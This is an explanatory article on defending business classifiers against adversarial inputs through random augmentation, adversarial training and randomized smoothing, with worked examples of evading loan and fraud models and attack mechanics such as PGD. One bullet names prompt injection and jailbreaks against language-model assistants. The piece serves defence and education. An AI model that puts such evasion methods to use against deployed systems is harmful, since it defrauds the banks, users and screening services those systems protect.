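# Data augmentation as a defence for business AI models against adversarial inputs

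## What are data augmentation and adversarial inputs?

Data augmentation means adding altered or synthetic examples to a machine-learning model's training data. It began as a remedy for scarce data. Researchers with too few pictures could turn, shift or stretch the ones they had and train on the copies as well. Companies now also use it to keep models that detect fraud, score credit or filter email working when inputs are messy or adversarial. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a deployed model err. The term "data augmentation" covers many techniques, and how much it helps against adversarial inputs depends heavily on the technique.

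### A loan application and a classifier

Most of the models concerned are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes such as "fraud" and "genuine". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues reckon that such predictive systems still make up most industrial uses of AI (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference text from the US standards institute NIST, 2025).

Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 past loans. Each row lists the applicant's income, debts and time in their current job, the amount and term of the loan, and a label showing whether the loan was repaid or defaulted. The training program starts with arbitrary weights for the fields other than the label. It computes a risk score for a row, compares the score with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the training rows many times. The bank holds back the remaining rows to test the trained model.

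Suppose a new applicant earns $2,400 a month, owes $9,000, has been in their job for eight months and wants to borrow $12,000 over four years. The model estimates a 31% chance of default, and the bank declines the application because it rejects anything above 25%. The applicant, or a broker who has seen many such decisions, then reapplies, stating an income of $2,900 a month and two years in the job. The estimate drops to 24% and the bank approves the loan, although the applicant is no more able to repay it than before.

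### Accidents, shifts and attackers

The same application could instead have suffered accidental corruption, which is unintended damage to a single input. A clerk might type $24,000 instead of $2,400, or a scanner might blur a payslip. The bank might also open branches in a region where people earn and borrow differently, so that applications in general no longer resemble the 50,000 old loans. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Nobody creates that difference to fool the model.

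The broker's version differs from both because the alteration depends on the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that learning methods for drifting data allow the world to change over time, but don't allow that change to depend on the classifier. If the bank retrains its model to give income less weight, typing errors continue as before, but the broker starts altering another field.

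Researchers have long measured robustness to accidental corruptions separately from robustness to deliberate attacks. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built tests for image classifiers out of ordinary corruptions and explicitly excluded worst-case attacks. They found that a defence attackers had already learned to bypass still gave substantial protection against common perturbations, so a good score on such perturbations is poor evidence that a model can resist attacks.

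Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a different attack and not the subject here.

In image research, an adversarial example usually has to look natural. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which a small, well-crafted change to a real picture, say of a panda, makes the network give the wrong answer although a person may see no difference. The requirement is often different for business inputs, where a spam email has to stay readable and a malicious program has to keep working, but neither needs to look unaltered.

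### What an attacker gains

The systems at issue have in common that somebody profits from a particular wrong answer.

- Payment fraud detection. The fraudster gets the money. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a paper on risk analysis, has a plain example: fraudsters find out that one huge transaction raises the chance of detection, and switch to smaller and more frequent ones.
- Credit scoring. The applicant gets a loan that the bank would otherwise refuse, or a better rate.
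- Malware detection. The attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. Researchers found a universal way to evade the AI detector of the security firm Cylance, though Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration and not an attack in the wild.
- Phishing and spam filters. The message or fake login page reaches people who may hand over passwords.
- Identity checks. The impostor opens an account or draws a benefit in another name. In the second half of 2020 the verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures among the methods.
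- Assistants built on language models. These read company documents and may take actions, so an attacker can use prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that the model reads, to divert it from its user's task and get at private data. With a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model give an answer it was trained to refuse, the gain is the answer itself.

Much real evasion is crude. Federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues report, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made with simple cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. A company that tests only against the most sophisticated laboratory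 attacks may therefore overlook the methods attackers currently use.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on adversarial inputs began with spam. By 2004 spammers had learned to insert harmless words into their emails and to break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game between filter and spammer. Their filter used naive Bayes, which scores each feature of an email by how strongly it points to spam, adds up the scores, and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. Each change the spammer could make lowers the total by some amount and has a cost, which includes lost persuasion, since an email that no longer helps sell the product is useless to its sender. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and leaves the email unchanged if that set costs more than a delivered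 email is worth.

That model assumed the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and showed how an attacker could instead learn enough about a linear classifier to build attacks on it. In practice, according to Biggio and Roli (2017) in *Wild Patterns*, spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, defenders responded with software that reads text from images, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat it.

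In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the results. They found such a change for every sample they studied. These changes were far more damaging than random noise. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06 found by the search reduced its accuracy to 0%.

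Another group, led by Biggio, independently found a similar method in the same year. Many papers date the field from the work on deep networks. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception, and they have a point, because the spam researchers had described both the attack and the arms race a decade earlier.

### Three kinds of augmentation

Random augmentation alters examples without regard to the model's weaknesses. Synthetic data comes from a generative model, a program fitted to the real data that produces new, similar examples. Adversarial training searches for examples that make the current model fail and trains the model on them with their correct labels.

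| | Image of an identity card | Row in the loan table | Phishing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | The card turned by three degrees and slightly blurred | Income moved up or down by 2% at random | A few random typing errors |
| Synthetic data | A new card picture from an image generator | An invented applicant who resembles past defaulters | A new email from a language model fitted to old ones |
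| Adversarial training | A forged card with the pixel changes that get it accepted, labelled "forged" | A defaulter's row with the income change that gets it approved, labelled "defaulted" | An email with the harmless words that get it through, labelled "phishing" |

Random augmentation also includes mixing records. A common method for rare classes such as fraud creates a new case by interpolating between two existing ones. This usefully balances the numbers of fraudulent and genuine cases, but it doesn't simulate an attacker.

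Adversarial training repeatedly searches for inputs on which the current model fails and trains the model on them. The search has to be repeated because the changed model fails on different inputs. Formally, the procedure minimises the model's error under the worst permitted alteration. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described it as a form of data augmentation that adds inputs which are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model, whereas ordinary augmentation adds variations that people expect to meet in use.

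The researchers also compared adversarial training with training on random noise. Their digit classifier originally got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Adversarial training cut that to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error almost unchanged, at 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another. This difference matters more than the exact figures, which are historical and come from one fast attack that the researchers used both to train and to test the model. The 17.9% is therefore not the error to expect from a determined attacker.

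Randomly altered copies of an image rarely contain anything like an adversarial attack, as a simple example shows. A model might multiply each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.25 will change every one in the harmful direction, which shifts the total by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 19.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.7.

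Adversarial training is therefore a form of data augmentation, but claims about "augmentation" often don't specify which kind is meant. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues classify both adversarial training and random Gaussian noise as data augmentation. They credit the category as a whole with promising results and relatively easy security improvements, but they did not test either method themselves. A buyer who sees "data augmentation" in a vendor's brochure should ask what the vendor added to the data and how it chose the additions.

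### Stating the attack and scoring the defence

A claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it specifies what the model is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without these assumptions, no experiment could properly contradict the claim. For the loan model, the assumptions might be that the applicant wants approval, sees only the bank's decisions, and can misstate income by up to 10% but cannot change the credit history.

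The 10% is a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make in a test. Researchers often write it as the Greek letter epsilon. In the digit experiment, epsilon was 0.25, so no pixel could change by more than a quarter of the range from black to white.

Tests of a model's defences differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and defences, and can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat those specific defences. In a black-box test, the attacker can typically only send inputs and see the answers. Grey-box tests fall in between. White-box tests are the most common in research, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defence most accurately.

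Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, craft adversarial inputs against it, and use them on the real model. When Szegedy and colleagues tested images made to fool one digit classifier on others, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, so this approach is unreliable but still a serious risk. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the system performs and roughly what data it must have been trained on.

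Suppose a model assesses ten loan applicants, five who will repay and five who will default. It approves all five good applicants and declines four of the five bad ones. Nine answers are right, so clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right, is 90%. The four declined applicants then alter their forms within the budget, and three get approved. Six of the ten answers are still right, so robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is three out of four attempts, or 75%. A tester who divided the three successes by all ten applications would report 30%, so it is worth checking which inputs a published rate includes as attempts.

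Choosing a model by its accuracy on clean inputs can also mean picking the wrong one. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, the more accurate of which performs worse than the other under stronger attacks. They therefore plot performance over a range of attack strengths instead of reporting a single number.

Accuracy is nearly useless for rare events. If 10 payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate. Fraud teams therefore score how well a model ranks cases. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (a fraud) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) against recall (the share of all frauds that are flagged).

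ROC AUC and PR-AUC can differ widely for the same model. If the model ranks 90 genuine payments highest, then the 10 frauds, then everything else, each fraud outranks 9,900 of the 9,990 genuine payments, which gives a ROC AUC of 0.99. But PR-AUC is only about 0.06, because an investigator working down the list would check 90 genuine payments before reaching the first fraud.

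## Do random alterations prepare a model for attacks or only for accidents?

Random alterations mostly prepare a model for accidents. A model trained on randomly altered pictures usually makes far fewer mistakes on blurred, noisy or foggy ones, but an attacker who searches for a harmful change still fools it most of the time. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers developed these methods for pictures and can measure both effects on the same model. Randomized smoothing is a partial exception. It uses random noise to guarantee protection against small attacks, but requires a company to change how it runs the finished model as well as how it trains it.

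### How the common methods alter a picture

A training program can apply a new random alteration to each picture on every pass through the data. In 200 passes, the model may see 200 versions of a single 32-by-32-pixel colour picture labelled "cat".

- Noise. The program draws a small random number for every pixel and adds it. The label stays "cat".
- Random cropping. The program adds a border of four pixels on each side and cuts a 32 by 32 window out of the enlarged picture at a random position. The cat moves a little and may lose an ear.
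- Cutout. The program blanks out a square at a random position, so that the model can't rely on a single detail.
- Mixup. The program picks a second picture, say of a dog, and a random share, say 30%. Each new pixel is 70% of the cat's pixel plus 30% of the dog's, and the label becomes 70% "cat" and 30% "dog".
- CutMix. The program copies a rectangle from the dog picture onto the same place in the cat picture. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of the picture, so the label becomes 75% "cat" and 25% "dog".
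- AugMix. The program makes three copies of the cat and puts each through its own chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it, slanting it or reducing the number of colours. It averages the three copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. The label stays "cat". Training also penalises the model when its answers for the original and the blended versions differ.

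Most of this also applies to a table of loan applications. Noise changes an income by a few dollars, Cutout blanks a field, and Mixup blends 70% of one applicant's data with 30% of another's. All six methods are random augmentation, so they take little compute but are limited in what they can do against an attacker.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar pictures

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues published AugMix in 2020 to help models classify corrupted pictures. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, retested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained on clean pictures and tested on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, motion blur and compression damage, at five levels of severity. AugMix reduced the error rate from 30.5% to 15.2%, and from 59.1% to 42.6% on a similar set with 100 classes.

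In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a larger network, whose accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 44% to 67% with AugMix.

AugMix doesn't always bring this benefit, though. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Yoo and Yoon measured an error of 69.37% without AugMix and 69.34% with it. They ran that test only once, with a small network and shortened training, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

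Distribution shift is harder to prepare for than corruption. Yoo and Yoon also trained models on some styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a style left out of training. AugMix raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.1% on one such benchmark and from 68.2% to 68.5% on another. On the second benchmark, the other four methods all did worse than ordinary training. Among them, DeepAug, which passes pictures through an image-to-image network, reduced accuracy to 44.7%.

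If a company's scanner blurs payslips, the company has good reason to train its model on blurred payslips. It has less reason to expect random alterations to help when it opens branches in a new region, because nobody chose those alterations to reflect the new customers.

### Why random changes rarely resemble an attack

In the earlier example with 784 pixels, random changes mostly cancelled out while an attacker's added up. The gap between the two effects widens as the number of features grows. A model of the same kind might have 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and give an input a score 1 above the decision threshold. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This brings the score down to the threshold, so any larger shift flips the decision.

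If every feature instead shifts by 0.05, five times as far as before, and a coin toss decides each direction, each shift moves the score up or down by 0.0005. The standard deviation of the total is then 0.0005 × √10,000, or 0.05. Flipping the decision would take a fall of 20 standard deviations, which in practice never happens.

When n features have equal weights and shift by equal amounts, the worst-case change in the score is n times the effect of one shift, while the typical random change is √n times that effect. The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of √n, which is 100 for the 10,000 features above and about 5.5 for a table with 30 columns.

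The gap is much smaller for business tables than for pictures, and unequal weights reduce it further. If one column has a weight of 1 and the other 29 have weights of 0.1, the advantage is about 3.4. But a random copy is still very unlikely to contain the attack itself, because with 30 columns the chance that every shift goes in the harmful direction is about one in a billion.

This also explains why training on the random copies has so little effect. In the 10,000-feature example, nearly all the copies score between 0.85 and 1.15 above the threshold. The model already classifies them correctly, so training has almost no error to reduce and changes the weights very little. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough around a given input for the same reasoning to apply. That reasoning fits their finding that training on random noise barely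 changed the error under attack.

Random copies also cover very few of the records an attacker could submit. Suppose a loan applicant can change six fields, and each has ten plausible values. The application then has a million variants, and 20 random copies cover 0.002% of them. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a model that has learned from one variant will usually treat similar ones in a similar way. But the attacker needs only one variant that works. If 100 of the million would get a bad loan approved, 20 random copies have about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. If the model simply adds up its fields and the attacker can see the score, the attacker can find the best variant in 60 tries by testing ten values for each field in turn.

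### What happens when researchers attack augmented models

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (Eghbal-zadeh et al., 2020) tested augmentation methods one at a time on CIFAR-10, comparing Mixup, new pictures from a generative model, and a "classical" mixture of flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes. The study varied the share of altered training pictures from 0% to 100% and trained three models at each setting.

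They then attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method. PGD calculates how each pixel affects the model's error, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases that error, brings the total change back within the budget if necessary, and repeats.

Mixup lowered the ordinary error rate but clearly raised the error rate under attack. The generated pictures did little for ordinary accuracy but made the models somewhat harder to attack. The classical alterations gave the lowest ordinary error rate, 5.4%, and also did better than Mixup under attack. A company therefore can't assume that a model whose ordinary accuracy has improved will also resist attacks better.

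The differences between the methods shrank as the attacks got stronger, because all the models were vulnerable. In the main tests, when the researchers increased the attack's search from 10 steps to 100, altering more of the training pictures raised the error under attack, even with the classical alterations.

Random noise did help to rank the models. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues drew 1,000 random points at a fixed distance around each test picture and counted how often the model's answer changed. Mixup models changed their answers most often and were also the easiest to attack. A model that is unusually sensitive to random noise is therefore probably a poor choice against attackers. But because of the square-root gap, a model that withstands random noise can still fail under attack.

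The developers of Mixup reported that it improved resistance to attacks. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues point out that those earlier models combined Mixup with classical alterations, and that the test used FGSM, a fast, single-step attack.

Wang and colleagues tested ten existing augmentation methods against several attacks. On CIFAR-10, the model without augmentation correctly classified 91% of clean pictures but only 0.4% of pictures altered by the PGD attack. CutMix raised accuracy under PGD to 4.9%, AugMix to 4.8% and Mixup to 6.2%. The best of the ten, a hybrid of Mixup and CutMix, reached 13.7%. On photographs of house numbers, Mixup reduced accuracy under PGD from 9.8% to 1.4%.

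Even the modest gains may have had little to do with the altered pictures. Mixup changes the labels as well as the images, and a label of 70% "cat" and 30% "dog" discourages the model from being too certain. Label smoothing has a similar effect without altering pictures. It replaces a label of 100% "cat" with, for example, 90% "cat" and small shares for the other classes.

When Wang and colleagues removed the soft labels from Mixup, its accuracy under FGSM fell from 21.1% to 3.9%, slightly below the 4.6% of ordinary training. Adding soft labels to ordinary training, without augmentation, raised its accuracy to 16.7%.

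Soft labels combined with random alterations did better than either alone. Adding soft labels to RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard alterations, raised its score under FGSM from 6.4% to 43.5%. But FGSM is a weak test, and a model with the same clean and FGSM scores got only 22.1% under PGD. Soft labels can also flatten the error signal that these attacks follow, so the attacks miss harmful inputs that still exist.

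There are other reasons to treat these figures as optimistic. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained model scored 68.0% against PGD and 49.0% against FGSM, although PGD takes many steps and should be a stronger attack than FGSM, which takes one. Wang and colleagues explain that the model had trained on the same PGD attack they used in the test, but a result like this usually raises the suspicion that the attack was poorly tuned. They also report no adaptive attack.

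Wang and colleagues' own method reached 48.8% under PGD when they combined it with other augmentations. But it isn't random augmentation, because it uses a generator they trained to make classifiers fail.

### When nearby copies help

Yoo and Yoon give a more favourable account of augmentation that explains a good deal about which methods work. They start from the idea of a flat minimum, a setting of the weights at which the error is low and changing them slightly makes little difference. At a sharp minimum, such a change raises the error steeply. Models at flat minima tend to do better on new data.

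One argument for data augmentation starts from the claim that a small change to an input has the same effect on the model's output as some small change to the model's weights. If the training copies fill the space immediately around each original, training keeps the error low throughout that space, and therefore also for a range of nearby weights. This makes the minimum flatter, which gives a tighter upper limit on the error for data that differ from the training data.

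The method must be able to produce every picture within some small distance of the original. On the 100-class pictures, about 2% of AugMix copies lay within a distance of 0.1, while StyleAug, which repaints a picture in another style, produced practically none within 0.5. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix (which blends in complex images such as fractals) led to flatter minima on CIFAR-10, but DeepAug and StyleAug did not do so consistently.

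The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 from the same experiments, so lower is better. In the fourth column, the attacker's budget limits the length of the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the last column, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and light.

| Training | Clean pictures | Accidental corruption | Attack, total length up to 0.5 | Attack, up to 8 steps per value |
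|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8% | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 4.4% | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 4.2% | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 4.3% | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAug | 19.1% | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| StyleAug | 9.4% | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The three methods that produce nearby copies do best on corrupted pictures, as the theory predicts. They also help a little against the attack with the smaller budget, which Yoo and Yoon count as support. But even PixMix, the best of them, fails on about two thirds of the attacked pictures, too often to protect a company from a determined opponent. Every model fails almost completely against the attack in the last column, which can make a change about 3.5 times as large. On a reduced version of ImageNet, AugMix slightly raised the error under the smaller attack, from 57.9% to 61.1%.

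The theorem guarantees little against attackers. Its upper limit on the error includes a term for how much the new data differ from the training data. That term reaches its maximum when the original source would almost never produce the new inputs, and the limit then allows any error rate. Attackers' inputs are of this kind. Heavily corrupted pictures are too, so even for accidents the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The theory also does not cover methods that change labels, such as Mixup.

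A team choosing an augmentation method can still benefit from measuring how close the altered copies lie to the originals. This costs very little, and the team can do it before paying for any training. CutMix is also useful when added to adversarial training, but the combination is a different defence from CutMix alone.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ) to the training examples. When the model is in use, the system makes many noisy copies of each new input, runs the trained model on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

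Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no alteration shorter than a radius R can change the winner of this vote:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning answer, and p₂ is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

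Suppose the bank from the earlier example measures each field in standard deviations and sets σ to 0.5. One standard deviation is $1,000 for income and 32 months for time in the current job. The model declines 90% of the noisy copies of an application and approves 10%, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The broker adds $500 to the income and 16 months to the time in the job, a shift of 0.5 in each field. The length of that change is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, which is more than R, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the model had declined 95% of the copies, R would have been 0.82, and the broker's changes could not have altered the decision.

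Random noise can provide a guarantee against attacks it doesn't resemble, because the vote among noisy copies depends on how close the original score is to the threshold. In the model with 10,000 features, noise with σ = 1 on each feature gives the score a standard deviation of 1. The score starts 1 above the threshold, so about 84% of the noisy copies stay on the right side. Putting 84% and 16% into the formula gives R = 1, which is exactly the length of the attacker's change of 0.01 on every feature.

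Cohen and colleagues proved that a linear model of this sort is the worst case, so the guarantee extends at least as far for any other classifier with the same vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) identifies this property as the reason a company can apply smoothing to any classifier without modifying it.

In the example, the noise on each feature was 1, and the change it protected against was 0.01 per feature. This factor of 100 is again the square root of the number of features. The system therefore has to tolerate a lot of noise to guarantee protection against a small change spread over many features.

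Smoothing classifies many randomly noised copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A model that wasn't trained on such noise will classify the copies badly, which makes the vote unreliable. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives this as the reason that smoothing an ordinary model tends to work poorly. Random augmentation in training therefore helps defend against deliberate attacks here, but only when combined with the vote.

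On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a stated radius will alter the result. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 49%, and the same system classified 67% of clean pictures correctly. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but blurs the details the model uses to tell pictures apart.

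Even the radius of 3 is small for an attack on the whole picture. A change of length 1 can move a single pixel across the full range from dark to light, but if it is spread evenly over 1,000 pixels, it moves each by only 8 of the 255 steps. If it is spread evenly over every colour value of a typical ImageNet picture, it moves each by less than one step.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computing, because the system estimates the vote shares from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system then gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing inputs towards an even vote, so a company needs a plan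 for the cases that the system leaves undecided.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still describes tens of thousands of runs per input as typical, and says that training on noise takes more computation and can lower accuracy on clean inputs. The paper proposes a version that replaces most of the sampling with calculation. By its own measurements, this version needs no noise in training and cuts the computation for certifying an input nearly tenfold, with larger reductions on small devices.

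The guarantee from smoothing often fits business data poorly, which is a more basic problem than the computation it requires. Standard Gaussian smoothing protects against changes up to the same total size in every direction, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, although researchers have developed variants that allow different distances in different directions. Fraudsters can rarely change every input equally. An applicant may be able to invent any employer but be unable to alter a credit history by a single day. Gaussian noise also has no obvious meaning for a postcode, a job title or a word in an email. Finally, the guarantee covers only whether the decision is stable, not whether it is correct. If the bank's model wrongly approves a forged application and nearly all its noisy copies, smoothing will certify that wrong approval as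 stable.

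## How does training on worst-case examples work, and what does extra data add?

For image models, adversarial training provides most of the measured protection against attacks. Extra data, whether from random alterations or an image generator, adds a smaller amount, mainly by reducing the overfitting that occurs when adversarially trained models have too little data. The protection applies to the kind of change used in training and may not extend to others.

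### The objective and the search

Madry and colleagues gave the standard formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Training looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture or a row in the loan table, and y is its correct label. θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, and f_θ is the model with those weights. δ (delta) is the change the attacker adds to the input, and S is the set of changes the budget allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. E is the average over the data, in practice over the training examples.

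In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change that gives the highest loss. In the outer part, the defender picks the weights that minimise the average of those losses.

For a deep network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time. The training program therefore approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack from the previous section. It starts from a random permitted change and repeats one update:

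δ ← proj_S( δ + α × sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)) )

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old δ. ∇_δ L is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how steeply the loss rises as each feature of the input increases. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, +1 or −1, and α (alpha) is the size of the step. The projection, proj_S, cuts any change to a feature that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

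*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used a typical setting of ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Eight steps can cross the permitted range, from −8/255 to +8/255. After the last step, the program updates the model's weights using the altered input. Repeating this search on every pass through the data makes training take several times as much computation.

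A weak search, such as a single FGSM step, can find changes far from the worst, and the model then learns to resist only weak attacks.

### One training step by hand

Suppose a fraud detector uses two fields, both scaled from 0 to 1. The first measures how unusual the payment amount is, and the second measures the account's age. Their weights are 2 and −1, and the detector flags any payment with a score above zero. A fraudulent payment with the values 0.6 and 0.5 scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the detector catches it.

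The fraudster can shift each field by up to 0.25. The most harmful change lowers the first field to 0.35 and raises the second to 0.75. The score drops to 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, and the payment goes through. PGD with a step of 0.1, starting from no change, finds this in three steps. Each field's shift grows to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, which the projection cuts back to 0.25.

The altered payment goes into training with its original label, "fraud". One update with logistic loss, a common loss function, and a learning rate of 0.2 moves the weights to about 2.04 and −0.92. The original payment now scores 0.76. The fraudster's best attack on the new weights lowers this to 0.02, so the detector catches the altered payment too.

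The same update on the unaltered payment would have produced weights of about 2.04 and −0.97. The best attack would still succeed, with a score of −0.01.

The attacker can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum was 3 at the start. The adversarial update reduced it to 2.96, because training on a fraud that appeared to come from an old account reduced the model's reliance on account age. The ordinary update increased the sum to 3.01. These differences are tiny, but a real training run repeats the update many thousands of times.

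### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network can usually continue long after it classifies every training picture correctly without getting worse on new ones. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, a network can get worse on new pictures under attack while it keeps improving on attacked versions of the training pictures, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their model's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the program first reduced the size of its weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

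The size of the drop varied widely. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. On photographs of house numbers, with a limit on the total length of the change, it fell by only 1.2 points. Larger networks reached higher peak robust accuracy but still declined afterwards. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor modern deep-learning theory fully accounts for the effect.

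The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures, attacked them at intervals during training, and kept the version of the model that did best. With a small network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test pictures.

They then tried random alterations as an alternative. Models trained to the end scored 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with Mixup, both below early stopping. Even when they chose the best point in training with hindsight, Cutout reached 53.3% and Mixup 53.7%, so neither added much to early stopping. The alterations were either too weak to prevent overfitting or so strong that the model could no longer fit the data well.

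Extra real pictures did help. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures that an ordinary classifier had labelled, and accuracy peaked at 59.8%. But it swung widely from one pass to the next and averaged only 52.9% over the last passes, so they still had to choose when to stop training.

With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched much of the field's recent progress. It scored 56.8%, against the 56.6% published for TRADES, a newer method that balances accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. A company comparing two robust models should check that both developers chose the stopping point in the same way.

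*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that during robust overfitting, clean accuracy keeps rising while robust accuracy falls. A team that monitors only clean accuracy will therefore tend to miss the problem and release a late, less robust version of the model.

### Why CutMix needs weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed that CutMix alone did not raise peak robust accuracy, but with CutMix, accuracy stayed level after the peak instead of falling. They suspected that CutMix would therefore work well with weight averaging.

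Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the model's weights and moves it slightly after every training step:

θ′ ← τ × θ′ + (1 − τ) × θ

θ is the current set of weights, θ′ is the running average, and τ (tau) controls how slowly the average changes. With τ at 0.999, the current weights contribute 0.1% at each step, so the average mostly reflects the last couple of thousand steps. Training continues as usual on θ. The finished product uses θ′.

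The researchers trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using ten search steps per picture and a budget of 8/255. For each setting, they trained two models with early stopping and kept the better one. The final test used a much stronger attack than training did. It combined parts of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for comparing defences, with another method that ran 200 steps from each of ten starting points. The table shows robust accuracy for one network with 36 million weights.

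| Random alterations during adversarial training | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

Without averaging, CutMix does slightly worse than cropping, which fits what Rice and colleagues found for Cutout and Mixup. It does 3.1 points better than cropping when averaging is added. On a network with 267 million weights, CutMix with averaging raised the best robust accuracy achieved without outside data from 57.14% to 60.07%.

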